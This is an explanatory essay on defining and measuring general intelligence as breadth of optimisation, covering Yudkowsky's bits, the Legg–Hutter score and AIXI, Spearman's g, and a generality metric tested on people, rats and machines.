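# General intelligence as breadth of optimisation in individuals, groups and coordinated AI systems

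## What does it mean to call intelligence a capacity to optimise?

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have studied it in people since the early twentieth century, mostly by comparing one person's test scores with another's. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) needed an idea that would also fit machines, and many adopted a different one, that a system is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in a wide range of circumstances. Intelligence in this sense does not require a brain or a single body. A crow could have some, and so could a shipping company or a set of computer programs that pass work to one another. Whether groups and AI systems are generally intelligent depends a good deal on which of the two ideas one uses, and on what "general" means for something with more than one member.

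### Steering towards a goal

To optimise is to steer a situation towards outcomes that rank high by some goal. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, explained this with a family car, the Toyota Corolla. A Corolla consists of roughly 10<sup>29</sup> atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms is a vehicle, and most of the arrangements that are vehicles would suit a driver less well than the Corolla does. Almost any rearrangement of its air conditioner's parts, for instance, would leave the car without working air conditioning. The designers therefore hit a very small target in a very large space of possible arrangements, though smaller targets exist, since faster and more economical cars are possible. Yudkowsky measures the power of an optimising process by how small a target it hits, usually in bits.

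Describing something as an optimiser is useful mainly when its goal is a better guide to what will happen than its mechanism is. Someone who plays against a strong chess computer cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win. By contrast, Yudkowsky (2008) points out in *Measuring Optimization Power* that saying a coin "wants" heads predicts nothing more than saying it always lands heads, which is already a full description.

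Intelligence requires more than optimising power. A program that tries every possibility will find the best one if it has unlimited time, so a measure that ignored the resources used would rank blind search highest, as a reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected. Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimising power by the resources used. Natural selection has produced butterflies, which human engineers cannot yet build, but it needed vastly more time and material than engineers use for what they do build. Range also matters, since the chess computer can hit tiny targets only on a chessboard. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI safety, combines the two qualifications in its working definition of intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization".

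### The definition on which others converge

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries and organisations, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The psychologist David Wechsler, who designed widely used intelligence tests, included acting purposefully and dealing effectively with one's environment in his definition. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, included "the ability to achieve goals in the world" in his. Legg and Hutter, both AI researchers, found three common features: intelligence belongs to an individual that interacts with its surroundings, it relates to success at some objective, and it depends on how well the individual adapts when objectives and surroundings change. They summarised the definitions as follows: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."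 An environment here can be any situation, task or problem.

The convergence is real but a little less impressive than it sounds. In *Universal Intelligence*, the longer paper that develops the definition, Legg and Hutter (2007) start from ten definitions that they picked because these take a similar perspective. Others in their collection fit less well, such as Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Yudkowsky, in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, complains that the dictionaries and psychologists in the collection offer only "black boxes containing human parts", and finds the kind of definition he wants among the AI researchers. Still, Legg and Hutter's verbal definition has held up with readers who dislike the mathematical version that followed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the reasoning behind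 the mathematical version but accepts that the verbal one resembles many definitions that tie intelligence to performance in decision making.

Defining intelligence in terms of goals makes reasoning, planning and memory possible causes of intelligence rather than parts of its definition. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and they allow that it could also be the effect of capacities humans lack. Stored knowledge is not enough by itself, since a library holds a great deal of it but pursues no goals. Speed of learning does count, and this is how Legg and Hutter deal with the question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. An adult who solves a problem at once may be drawing on experience, while a slow enough search will eventually solve it with hardly any intelligence. They want to capture the ability to adapt as fast as the problem allows,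 which lies between these two cases.

Calling intelligence a capacity to optimise also implies that it comes in degrees. Systems differ in how many goals they can achieve and in how many kinds of environment, and no natural point separates the intelligent ones from the rest. McCarthy wrote of "varying kinds and degrees" of intelligence in people, many animals and some machines. The engineer James Albus, whom MIRI quotes, wanted a definition that would cover everything from an insect to Einstein and from a thermostat to the most sophisticated possible computer.

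Much of the public argument about AI is nevertheless over a yes-or-no question, whether a system has artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI at about the level of one person; artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be far above that. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed six levels in 2023, from "No AI" to "Superhuman", but did not specify which tasks to use or how many of them make a system general. In the journal *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that machines already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, summarises their definition as breadth plus depth, without a requirement of perfection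 or universality. Marcus replies in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks for AI, does not entail general intelligence. Treating intelligence as a matter of degree removes the dispute over where to draw the line, but it does not answer Marcus's objection, which is about how far test results carry over to other circumstances.

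Some psychologists think the notion of general intelligence is mistaken. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," Alison Gopnik told Scientific American. She argues that different problems need different abilities, which can interfere with each other. For example, young children learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons they plan badly. This is a good argument against a single all-purpose faculty, but the goal-based definition does not need one, because it concerns only how much a system achieves and over what range. Gopnik's trade-offs do, however, make it harder to rank systems. If one system learns better and another plans better, which is more intelligent depends on how much weight each kind of task gets, and Legg and Hutter concede that choosing the weights is a fundamental problem.

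### What psychologists measure instead

The psychological tradition starts from scores. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported on a preparatory school with 33 boys, 22 of whom took music lessons. He had the boys' examination results in four subjects, adjusted for age, a test of how finely each boy could tell two nearly identical tones apart, and a ranking of the musicians by ability. He computed the correlation between every pair of these measures. A correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they have no such relation, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The table gives his figures, with a bottom row from a later method.

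| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
| *Loading on g* | *0.96* | *0.88* | *0.80* | *0.75* | *0.67* | *0.65* |

Every correlation was positive, so a boy who did well in classics tended to do well in mathematics, and even in telling tones apart. Spearman concluded that all these activities drew, to different extents, on some "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", and he deliberately left its nature open.

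Factor analysis is the statistical method that turns such a table into a single factor. It treats each score as the sum of two parts: a quantity *g*, which a boy brings to every test, and a remainder that belongs to one test alone. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with *g*. If the remainders have nothing to do with one another, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings:

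$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

The method then finds the loadings that best reproduce the whole table. For classics and French, the product of the loadings is 0.96 × 0.88, or about 0.84, and the observed correlation is 0.83. For pitch and music, the product is 0.44 and the observed correlation is 0.40. No pair is off by more than 0.06, so six loadings approximately reproduce all fifteen correlations. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that *g* accounts for, which ranges from 92 per cent for classics to 42 per cent for music.

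One small school is weak evidence, but psychologists have since found positive correlations across many sets of mental tests, and *g* typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people's scores. Larger sets of tests also need further factors for narrower groups of skills. The cause of *g* is much less clear. Godfrey Thomson, a contemporary and critic of Spearman, showed that the same pattern can arise without any general ability. If the mind has many small, independent elements and every test draws on a large sample of them, any two tests will share some elements, so their scores will correlate.

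Whatever its cause, *g* describes differences within a population, not how general any one member is. If a workshop tests a hundred pocket calculators, some with failing batteries, on six kinds of sum, the ones with good batteries will do better on all six. Factor analysis will then find a strong general factor among machines that can only do arithmetic. If the test-takers are instead a hundred identical copies of a very versatile program, and all give the same answers, their scores will not vary. There will then be no correlations from which to extract *g*, however much the program can do.

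The same limit applies to IQ, which ranks a person against other people. Legg and Hutter think this makes it unsuitable for machines, because some could outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the comparison population keeps changing. IQ can also mislead about people. Gary Lupyan, a psychologist who doubts that IQ tests capture a general ability, observes that today's high-school pupils pass calculus classes that were out of reach for people a few centuries ago, but he does not think this makes the pupils more intelligent. Under the goal-based definition, however, someone who can solve more problems has a wider reach, wherever the knowledge came from.

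*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) draws a related distinction for AI, between calling a system general because it performs well over a broad range of tasks and supposing that a hidden trait, intelligence, explains why it does. The paper argues that evaluators need only the broad performance. It shows that AI models which score higher on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence, do not reliably score higher on LMArena, which ranks models by human preference. This result counts against the puzzles as a predictor of usefulness more than against a hidden trait, which might need better tests. But the conceptual point does not depend on this evidence, since evaluators can measure how much a system does without first deciding what makes it able to do it.

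### Individuals, groups and coordinated AI systems

In Legg and Hutter's definition, an "agent" is anything that receives perceptions from its surroundings and sends actions back. A company fits that description about as well as a dog does, since it takes in orders and invoices and puts out goods and payments. A reader of *Optimization* raised a related question about how much of a person's optimising is his own. He remarked that he might build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island he could build only a litter for carrying people, or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of optimisation processes and avoided the word "optimizer", because building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science.

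There are three kinds of system to compare. An individual is a single animal, person or AI model. A group is several individuals, such as a committee or a firm. The third kind is a coordinated set of AI tools or agents. An AI model is a program that has learned from data how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions, often with software tools, to complete a task; Legg and Hutter use "agent" more broadly. A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that exchange messages or divide work to produce a result. Many such systems include a router, which assigns each task to a tool or agent.

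A system with members can be general in at least four senses, and it may be general in one but not the others. Hospitals provide an example of each sense.

- Coverage means that for each task, some member can do it. A hospital can both set bones and dispense drugs because it employs a surgeon and a pharmacist.
- A common factor means that groups which do well at one task tend to do well at others. To find one, a researcher would compare many hospitals and might discover that those with the fewest infections also make the most accurate diagnoses.
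- A gain from interaction is whatever a group achieves beyond the same members working separately with the same resources. A transplant team can complete an operation that its surgeons, nurses and anaesthetist could not complete one at a time.
- Group agency means that the group has goals and beliefs of its own and acts on them as one. A hospital may adopt a ten-year plan and still be pursuing it after everyone who voted for the plan has left.

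## How can optimisation capacity be put on one scale?

Comparing a surgeon, a hospital and a set of AI agents requires a common unit, and there are two well-known proposals. Yudkowsky scores a result by how improbable it would be to do as well by chance. Legg and Hutter score the system itself by averaging its success over every environment that a computer could simulate. Both measures have exact definitions, but both depend on choices that can change which system scores higher.

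### Optimisation power in bits

To apply the measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*, one lists the possible outcomes, ranks them by the system's preferences, and finds the share that are at least as good as the one the system achieved. The negative base-2 logarithm of that share is the optimisation power in bits:

$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one achieved}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

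A lock with ten on-off switches opens at only one of its 1,024 settings. Opening it means hitting a target of 1 in 1,024, which is 10 bits because 1,024 is 2<sup>10</sup>. Each further bit halves the target, so 20 bits is about one in a million. Achieving the second best of eight outcomes also counts, and is worth 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

Counting works when all outcomes are initially equally likely. Otherwise, we need a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, shows that the bits then express how unlikely an outcome at least this good was by default. An action with uncertain results can also be scored by averaging the bits over its possible results.

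Yudkowsky also treats a highly optimised outcome as evidence that something was optimising. But a reader pointed out that if every optimiser that might have been at work would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce one that good only once in 1,024 tries. The bits measure only how unlikely the outcome is by chance, while the inference also depends on how likely it is if an optimiser was at work.

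Bits from independent tasks add up because their probabilities multiply. If ten people each open a ten-switch lock, the combined outcome has a chance of 1 in 2<sup>100</sup>, which is 100 bits. Opening a single lock with 100 switches also counts as 100 bits, provided that only one setting opens it. A person who tries one setting a second needs at most 17 minutes to open a small lock, but at that rate ten people who divided up the settings of the large one would need about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> years to try them all. A group's total can therefore grow with its headcount even if the group is no better than one member at a problem that cannot be split into smaller ones. Repetition also raises the total. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, added more bits with every game it won, without becoming a better player.

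The size of the target is also a poor guide to how hard it is to hit. Suppose the large lock clicks whenever a switch is in the right position. One person could then open it in under two minutes, and this would still count as 100 bits. Shane Legg argued in the comments on *Optimization* that a tiny target in a huge space is trivial to find if the space slopes towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find. A reader of *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* gave the extreme case of writing ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two sequences qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, but a few lines of code can do it. Writing ten million digits that play as a pleasant song counts as fewer bits, because many more sequences qualify, but it is much harder.

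Yudkowsky replied that the repeated digits look easy only because a person sees the short program at once. The song would be easier for a solver that could only submit guesses and learn whether they were right. He therefore distinguishes the difficulty a person feels, the optimisation power a solution exerts and the intelligence that went into it. This is consistent, but it concedes most of Legg's point, because Yudkowsky had introduced the bits to quantify the power of a mind, and a few lines of code can score highly without being a powerful mind.

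Two further weaknesses concern the inputs to the calculation. One is the default distribution. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* observed that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. The number of bits will differ only if the default probabilities already reflect this, so whoever sets those probabilities has already largely judged the difficulty. The other weakness is that a ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The review tried to fix this by replacing ranks with numerical values measured upwards from the worst outcome, but adding a catastrophe that has no chance of happening can then make the score arbitrarily low.

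Bits work well for describing how far a result is from chance within a single problem, provided people agree on the possible outcomes and their default probabilities. They work much less well for comparing systems that do very different things, such as a chess program and a hospital.

### The Legg–Hutter score

Legg and Hutter put the system itself on the scale by combining its expected success in all environments into a weighted sum:

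$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- Υ (upsilon) is the score.
- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.
- *E* is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
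- *V* is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment μ.
- *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if the guess is correct. The actions are the guesses 0, 1 and 2, the observation is how the coins fell, and the money is the reward. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good player will notice after a while and change the guess. The agent learns the goal from the rewards, much as a dog does from treats. Because Legg and Hutter limit the total reward, they don't have to decide how far ahead an agent should plan. Any fixed horizon would be too short for some task. For example, five moves are enough for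 noughts and crosses but not for chess.

The factor 2<sup>−*K*</sup> gives simple environments more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit in an environment's shortest description. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although a more complicated formula also fits them and gives 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations should do well on average, and the weighting raises its score. However, the weights do not measure difficulty, since an elaborate environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does is complex but easy.

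A toy case shows how much the weights matter. Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, whose shortest descriptions are one, two and three bits long. A specialist gets all the available reward in A and none elsewhere, while a generalist gets half the available reward in each.

| | A (weight 1/2) | B (weight 1/4) | C (weight 1/8) | Weighted sum | With equal weights of 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
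| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4375 | 0.5 |

The specialist scores higher than the generalist under Legg and Hutter's weights but lower under equal weights, although neither's abilities change. A high score can therefore come from strong performance in a few heavily weighted environments or from moderate success in many, so some researchers prefer to measure breadth separately.

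The specialist does well here because its one environment is the simplest. Deep Blue's one environment, chess, carries little weight because its rules take a fairly long program to describe. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards after which observations. That learner cannot master a game that rewards switching between "up" and "down", because it ignores its own previous move. A version that also uses the last two rounds can, and it gets a higher score. Legg and Hutter are less sure where people rank. A person should cope with very simple environments, but the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they think some learning algorithms might compare well with it.

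AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has by definition the highest possible score on this scale, which some researchers also use to define ASI. It considers every computable environment, weighting each by its simplicity and by how well it accounts for events so far. It then works through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Even AIXI does not succeed everywhere, because it has to learn which environment it is in. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks of each one, "Yes or No?" Saying yes wins the note, except in the thirteenth round, when he shoots anyone who says it. A clever player will have learned to say yes by then, while a less intelligent one may survive by luck. The score averages over environments so that such luck does not count as intelligence.

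### What the score depends on

Nobody can compute the score exactly. Finding an environment's shortest description requires knowing whether any shorter program will eventually produce the right output, and no general method can determine that for programs that are still running. AIXI is incomputable for the same reason, and even if *K* were known, the calculation would be impractically long. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition is different from a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no regularities, though in practice they can check only for some. A test of intelligence could similarly sample environments at random and use a computable substitute for *K* that also counts a program's running time. The C-Test, an existing test for people, uses such a substitute to grade letter puzzles. The series *a, d, g, j*, which continues with *m*, has a complexity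 of 9. Legg later worked on AIQ, a sampling test for learning programs, which a participant in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* thought much more reasonable than Yudkowsky's bits. So the score can still be useful as an approximation, as many other scientific quantities are.

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem, because the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, or in effect on the programming language. Switching languages changes *K* by at most the length of a translating program. This matters little for long descriptions, but a difference of 10 bits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. In the toy case, an agent that succeeds only in C scores 0.125. In a language where C has the one-bit description and A the three-bit one, the same agent scores 0.5, higher than the generalist. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that agents' rankings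 can change this way, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed how badly the choice of reference machine can affect AIXI. They considered environments that give no further reward to an agent once it departs from some fixed behaviour, and chose a reference machine on which such an environment has a very short description. On that machine AIXI keeps to the fixed behaviour, however foolish, as long as it still brings in some reward. They also proved that nearly any behaviour a computer can carry out gets close to the top score on some reference machine. The machines in these proofs are contrived, and nobody would choose one for a real test, but the proofs show that mathematics alone does not supply a neutral weighting. People have to choose a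 weighting for reasons that come from outside the theory.

Critics have also argued that general intelligence is impossible, citing the no-free-lunch theorems that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems show that all methods that search for good solutions without testing the same one twice do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem. For example, suppose that three closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, that all eight ways of filling them are equally likely, and that the aim is to find a 1 quickly. Whatever the opened boxes contain, the next is as likely to hold a 0 as a 1. Learning from the opened boxes therefore doesn't help, and no strategy beats any other on average.

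Legg and Hutter reply that their weights are not even, so the theorems do not apply. Real problems do have regularities, and a doctor's experience with earlier patients helps with the next one. This justifies uneven weights in general, but not the particular weights 2<sup>−*K*</sup>, because the tasks people care about, such as treating patients or running a railway, do not matter in proportion to the brevity of their descriptions. The theorems do establish that a system can be general only relative to some assumption about which problems are likely or important.

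A score for success requires a goal. Yudkowsky's measure in bits depends on the system's own preferences, which an observer may not know. After any 30 coin tosses, one could claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's safeguard is to count how much evidence is used up in inferring that a mind exists, what it wants and how powerful it is. Supposing a mind is worthwhile only if it then predicts more than that amount. Legg and Hutter avoid the problem by supplying the goal as a reward, but this introduces a different ambiguity. When a rat fails a test, it may be unable to solve the task or may never have worked out what the task was.

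Groups may lack a consistent set of preferences. Suppose a committee of three votes on options X, Y and Z. One member ranks them X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Yudkowsky discusses the same pattern in evolution, where gene variant A can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A. He concludes that a process that follows such a cycle is not optimising. The committee's choice among X, Y and Z therefore has no score in bits, even though each member has a clear ranking. A researcher can still set the committee an external goal, such as solving a puzzle, and measure how well it does.

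### Power and borrowed resources

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that powerful political leaders are very competent, but that their power comes mainly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to work with them, and only to a small extent from superior thinking. He had defined intelligence in a conversation as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, and was asked whether this made Donald Trump the most intelligent person alive, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that the definition would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. By contrast, Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. Britain had many people like him, and Patel thinks they helped it build a global empire. On this view, much of the benefit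 of intelligence goes to the society around the person who has it. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and does not expect a single AI to outthink everyone.

The economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky in 2008 what distinguished his notion of intelligence from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. This is a strong objection to counting bits, because a ruler such as Stalin, whose orders millions of people carried out, could hit very small targets. It has less force against the Legg–Hutter score, because Stalin's office was a feature of one environment. He would have had to guess like anyone else in the game with the two coins, and very few of the environments in the sum contain a Soviet state. But this defence assumes that the agent is Stalin alone. If the agent also includes his officials and police, they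 enter every environment with him, and the score is for the whole regime.

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which calls for dividing the bits of optimisation by the resources used. A reader of *Optimization* objected that if intelligence is the ability to shape the world, cutting off a man's limbs makes him less intelligent. Yudkowsky replied that it makes him less powerful, and that if he could still shape the world as he wished, he must be very intelligent. A dictator with a huge apparatus achieves many bits of optimisation but also uses many resources.

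Legg and Hutter regard efficiency as an important aim for engineers, but they do not divide by resources in their definition of intelligence. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Their example is persuasive for resources inside a system, but it does not address Patel's case, where most of the resources belong to other people.

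Dividing bits of optimisation by resources used does not work well even for computers. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky compares a mind that gets 40 bits from a trillion operations with one that gets 80 bits from two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, but he doubts that they are equally well designed, and a comparison with blind search supports his doubt. If each operation could test one possibility, blind search would need about a trillion operations to find a 40-bit target, so the first mind might be doing no better than blind search. An 80-bit target would take blind search about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, some 600 billion times as many as the second mind used. Because each extra bit doubles the work of blind search, a better comparison would measure how far each mind exceeds what blind search could do with the same resources.

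That still leaves the problem of counting the resources. Hanson proposed using the economists' production function, which describes how output changes as each input changes. Yudkowsky answered that many inputs and outputs do not come in interchangeable units. If someone writes a unique essay from a thousand unique memories, for example, there is no obvious way to measure the resources used. Market prices put everything into one unit, but they rely on the judgement of the people who trade, so they cannot be used to measure the intelligence of the economy as a whole. Yudkowsky called his division "handwaving" and said he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which some pairs of minds have no definite ranking.

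Dividing optimisation power by resources mostly fails when the resource is people. Counting heads treats an engineer and a clerk as equal inputs. Counting wages would overrate Stalin, whose labour camps paid prisoners little or nothing. Weighting each person by intelligence would be circular, because the division is meant to define intelligence. A participant in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* argued that Yudkowsky's measure already implicitly accounts for the use of resources such as memory and computing time. That is reasonable for a system that has better uses for those resources, but a ruler who places no value on his subjects' time will ignore how much of it he uses.

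The result also depends on when the measurement starts. Stalin was a cobbler's son who rose to command a state. If we start measuring in 1900, his control of the state is one of his achievements, but if we start in 1930, it is a resource he already had. Neither date is more correct, and the choice decides whether his skill at gaining power counts in his favour or against him.

Leaders can still be compared when they direct the same people. If two managers run the same department with the same staff and budget, and one gets better results on a wide range of tasks, that manager ranks higher, and there is no need to put a value on each member of staff. If the departments differ, there may be no answer to which manager ranks higher. Stalin would have to be compared with another person in the same office at the same time, and there was no such person.

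Optimisation capacity is easier to put on one scale for AI systems because computing power, unlike human labour, comes in largely interchangeable units. A reader who replied to Patel pointed out that the number of copies of an AI model depends on the available computing power, and imagined thousands of nearly identical copies pursuing common goals. Such a system would have some of the authority over many workers that Patel considers decisive. A researcher can give the same amount of computing power to a single agent or to a team of copies, set them the same tasks, and see which does better. The comparison becomes difficult again once the system hires people, because their labour is less interchangeable.

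## How is breadth separated from strength?

The Legg–Hutter score combines how hard a system's tasks can be with how evenly it performs across them, although these can vary separately. Suppose half the jobs at a repair shop are washing machines and half are ovens, and faults in both range in difficulty from 0 to 10. An all-rounder can mend any fault up to difficulty 5 in either appliance, while a specialist can mend any fault in a washing machine but none in an oven. If jobs of every difficulty are equally common, each repairer can do half the work. An average over jobs therefore gives them the same score, even though the specialist can't mend the simplest oven fault.

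How little someone's results vary from task to task is a misleading measure of breadth when the tasks differ in difficulty. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* with two hypothetical test-takers who each get 15 of 24 questions right. The questions are grouped into six tasks of four. The first test-taker gets at least one question right in every task, while the second gets none right in two of them, so the first looks more general. But the second is consistently good on easy questions and fails on the harder ones. The first fails every question in one of four subject areas, including the easy ones, and the grouping into tasks hides this.

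### Capability and generality

The group, which includes computer scientists and psychologists, therefore starts from a curve. Difficulty *h* runs along the horizontal axis, and the height ψ(*h*) is the share of tasks of that difficulty that the system solves. Capability is the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$$

For the all-rounder, this is a rectangle 5 wide and 1 high. For the specialist, it is 10 wide and only one half high, because half the jobs at every level involve washing machines. Both have a capability of 5.

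Generality depends on where the area lies. *M* adds up the successes, weighting each by its difficulty. The spread *S* then measures how far *M* exceeds the smallest value possible for that capability, and generality Γ is the reciprocal of the spread:

$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh \qquad S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2} \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

*M* is smallest when a system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it. The curve is then a single step, *M* equals Ψ²/2, and the spread is zero. The table adds a third, unusual repairer who can do only the hard jobs.

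| | Ψ | *M* | *S* | Γ | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mends everything up to 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Mends half the jobs at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Mends only jobs harder than 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 | −1 |

Normalised generality, in the last column, can be compared across tests with different difficulty scales. It is 0 for anyone whose success does not depend on difficulty, and negative for anyone who does better on hard tasks than on easy ones.

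High generality makes a system predictable. If its curve is a perfect step, you can tell whether it will solve a task from the task's difficulty alone. If two systems both have perfect steps, the more capable one can do everything the other can. If harder tasks take more resources, a step also reaches a given capability with the fewest resources, which Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest as a reason why evolution might favour generality. Their argument assumes that all tasks are equally likely and equally rewarded. When some kinds of task never arise, a specialist in the others is the better choice.

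Generality in this sense is evenness, so more general does not mean better, and generality needs to be read alongside capability. Someone who can mend all of the very easiest faults but no others also has infinite generality. If the all-rounder learns to mend everything between 9 and 10 as well, capability rises to 6 but the spread rises from 0 to 2.8, so generality drops to 0.35 even though the all-rounder has lost no ability.

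A flat curve is also ambiguous, because it could belong to the specialist or to someone with a 50 per cent chance of completing any repair job. In *I.G*, the notes in which he first set out the measure, Hernández-Orallo (2018) deals with this by counting a task as solved only if the system would succeed on at least, say, 70 per cent of attempts. The specialist would still solve half the jobs, but the inconsistent repairer would solve none. This requires repeated attempts at each task, which is a problem when testing people because they remember the answers.

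Dhar and colleagues use the same kind of curve but calculate spread differently, by adding up the squared distances of the solved tasks from their average difficulty. This gives 3.2 both for the repairer who mends everything up to 5 and for the one who mends only jobs harder than 5. A repairer who could mend everything in the shop would have a spread of 9.1, and so would count as less general than the specialist, whose spread is 6.5. The 2021 formula does not have this problem.

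### Tests on people, rats and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to results from people, other animals and machines. Four of their tests involved living subjects and had a difficulty scale based on the tasks themselves, not on how many test-takers failed them.

| Test | Test-takers | What makes a task harder | Mean normalised generality | Correlation between generality and capability |
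|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Structure of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Complexity of the rule | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques, 6 neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | Number of odours to remember | 0.28 | 0.16 |

In the maze test, each person tried 23 mazes and had to find the route that collected the most yellow dots. Larger mazes and longer routes are among the features that make such mazes harder. Capability was almost uncorrelated (0.03) with generality, which measures how evenly a person succeeded. About 13 per cent of people had negative generality. They may have relied on a habit that suits only some mazes, such as staying near the middle, though with only 23 mazes each, luck could also explain some of these cases. In a factor analysis of the same data, no factor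 was dominant, and none explained more than 12.3 per cent of the variation. Some individuals were still very general, which *g* could not have shown because it describes a population.

The letter series came from the C-Test. Two of the programs looked for regular steps through the alphabet. They had high capability but were less general than most people. They could solve some difficult series of the kind they were written for, but failed on simple series that followed another rule. This is the paper's clearest case of strength without breadth. Among the people alone, generality and capability had a positive correlation of 0.36.

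Object recognition is the exception to the pattern of weak correlations, with a correlation of 0.92 between generality and capability. People, macaques and neural networks (programs that had learned to recognise objects from examples) saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. People came top in both generality and capability. But the correlation rests on only eight points, because the data pooled 1,472 people into one result and five macaques into another. The range of difficulty was also narrow, and a system that gets nearly everything right has little room to be uneven. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that the set-up may have produced the correlation. A more reliable finding is that people and macaques always scored above 60 per cent on the easiest pictures, and none of the networks did.

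In an odour memory task, rats had to tell new odours from ones they had already met, with up to 72 to remember. Researchers often score this task by how many correct choices a rat makes in a row from the start, which assumes that its memory fills up and then fails. For most of the rats, however, accuracy barely changed as the number of odours grew. A rat that was right 90 per cent of the time however many odours it had met would have a normalised generality of 0. This would be better explained by the number of odours having little effect on difficulty than by the rat being a specialist. Low generality can therefore mean either that a system's performance is uneven or that the researchers chose the wrong scale of difficulty.

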